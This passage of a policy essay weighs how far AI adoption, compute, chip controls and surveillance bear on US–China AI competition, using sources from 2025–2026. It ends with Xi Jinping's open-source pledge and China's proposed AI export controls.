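Jeffrey Ding, who co-wrote the 2023 essay, has argued for years that analysts pay too much attention to who invents a technology. In his 2024 book on technology and great powers, he claims that electricity, computers and other general-purpose technologies changed the balance of power as many industries slowly adopted them. The country that gained most was the one with enough trained engineers to spread the technology, even when others had made the main discoveries. If AI follows this pattern, a lead of a few months in the best model matters much less than how well ordinary companies use AI over decades.

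In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding applies the theory to China and finds a weakness. Chinese businesses have been slow to adopt earlier information technologies, and AI faces regulatory obstacles and a shortage of skilled people.

Chan, and Luong in a paper for the US–China Commission, rate China's prospects more highly. Both emphasise "AI Plus", a programme the State Council formalised in August 2025. It promotes AI in science, industry, public services and government, and aims for more than 70% adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials could easily meet these targets by counting every new phone with an AI assistant, so the targets are better evidence of the government's priorities than of productivity.

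Luong describes two loops. In the "digital" loop, free models attract developers, whose improvements attract more developers. In the "physical" loop, factories and robots use AI and produce data that companies can use to improve it. Chip controls mostly affect the digital loop. Luong concludes that even successful controls may not prevent China from gaining an advantage through manufacturing.

The physical loop is plausible, but there is little evidence that it already works. Chan notes that the Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 and that some carmakers are experimenting with humanoid robots on assembly lines, but this doesn't show that data from the robots have improved models. Chan also considers the American companies Waymo and Tesla the leaders in autonomous driving, which depends on data from the physical world.

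Measures of adoption give mixed results. The table's robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics, its user figures from Microsoft, and its price and investment figures from Luong.

| Measure | China | United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | 295,000 | 34,000 | Many robots only repeat programmed movements |
| Working-age people using AI tools, late 2025 | 16% | 28% | Microsoft has limited data on Chinese services |
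| Price per million tokens, January 2026 | $1.20 (Kimi K2.5) | $4.81 (GPT-5.2) | A low price encourages use but doesn't measure it |
| Investment by major cloud companies, 2025 | Under $40 billion | At least $350 billion | Another estimate for China is $98 billion |

China's official internet survey counted 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5% of the population, more than twice Microsoft's estimate. The two estimates differ too much to say confidently which country's population uses AI more. Neither figure measures whether companies have become more productive.

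Downloads are an even less direct measure. Luong counts more than 100,000 models that developers have built on Alibaba's Qwen, and Chan reports that Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for customer service. But under Ding's theory, Airbnb's use of a free Chinese model is American adoption, and most of the economic benefit goes to Airbnb and its customers. China may gain influence over technical standards, but foreign use of its free models doesn't make Chinese factories more efficient.

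A country also can't spread AI through its economy without the chips to run it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones that year, and argued that America's real advantage would be its total compute. The prediction was wrong on Epoch AI's index, but the argument about compute has held up better. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's* also says America's advantage is its capacity to deploy AI at scale. Moonshot turned away new subscribers after K3's launch, a small example of how a chip shortage limits adoption.

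The adoption argument is a good reason not to judge the contest solely by who has the best model. It doesn't make chip controls irrelevant, and it doesn't yet favour China.

### Surveillance as proof and as warning

Some people treat China's surveillance systems as proof that the country is good at AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *China isn’t the AI juggernaut the West fears*, a reposted commentary, begins with a Chinese state television film in which cameras in Shenzhen identify jaywalkers and shame them publicly. The film presents this as technological prowess, but the commentary calls it a narrow means of domestic control.

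The evidence better supports the commentary. A country's skill at face recognition is a poor guide to how good its language models are, and much of the Xinjiang platform seems to have run on simple rules.

Surveillance is somewhat better evidence for the adoption argument, because the Chinese state created a market by buying the product. In *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, Huang recommends a similar method for AI in general, in which government departments create demand so that companies improve their products. Police contracts did lead face recognition companies to release more commercial software. But police can impose cameras on people, whereas a factory or hospital will stop using AI that doesn't help.

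Others cite China's surveillance as a warning of what it would do with a lead in AI. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* contrasts a future in which democracies have a commanding lead with one in which the Chinese Communist Party is competitive near the frontier, and calls for tighter chip controls. Anthropic fears "automated repression on a far greater scale", according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Distillation Attacks Let China Nearly Match US AI Models*. It would also benefit commercially from controls on its Chinese rivals. The open letter *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* uses human rights to support a different policy, urging democracies to remove obstacles to AI progress.

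Strong evidence supports the warning about values. The Xinjiang records show how the authorities used data and software against people who had done nothing violent, and with more capable models they could read far more of what people write. This is a good reason not to sell surveillance technology to the Chinese police. It also gives some support to chip controls, since a shortage of chips seems to have limited at least one surveillance company.

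China's use of AI for repression is weak support for deregulating AI in the United States. An American lead in frontier models did not prevent the repression in Xinjiang, which required no frontier model, and China's record does not make an unsafe American model safer. Someone who fears automated repression could just as consistently want stricter limits on how American police use AI.

### Beijing's own account

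The Chinese government presents itself as the more cooperative power. On 17 July 2026, the day after Moonshot announced K3, Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo by one country. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports that he promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. He also warned against stretching national security to put one country's interests above all others', an obvious reference to the United States.

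Xi committed China to open-source AI in the same speech. Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he knew of no earlier public statement on the subject by a senior Chinese leader. He thinks Chinese laboratories first released their weights to get users, attention and feedback. The policy also suits the government, because free models build goodwill in countries that can't afford American ones.

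China's commitment to open models may have limits. On 1 October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the country's most powerful models were unlikely to remain freely downloadable. Two weeks later, China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through a programming interface, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign customers could therefore still query such a model in China, but might not be able to run it themselves.

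The proposal fits Fedasiuk's prediction, although its effect on open-weight models depends on which technologies the final rules restrict and whether publishing weights counts as deployment abroad. It is also hard to reconcile with Xi's warning about national security, since China is now considering the kind of controls it condemns the United States for using. The cooperation Xi promised in Shanghai was mainly about spreading AI to more countries, which is quite different from agreeing to slow frontier development.
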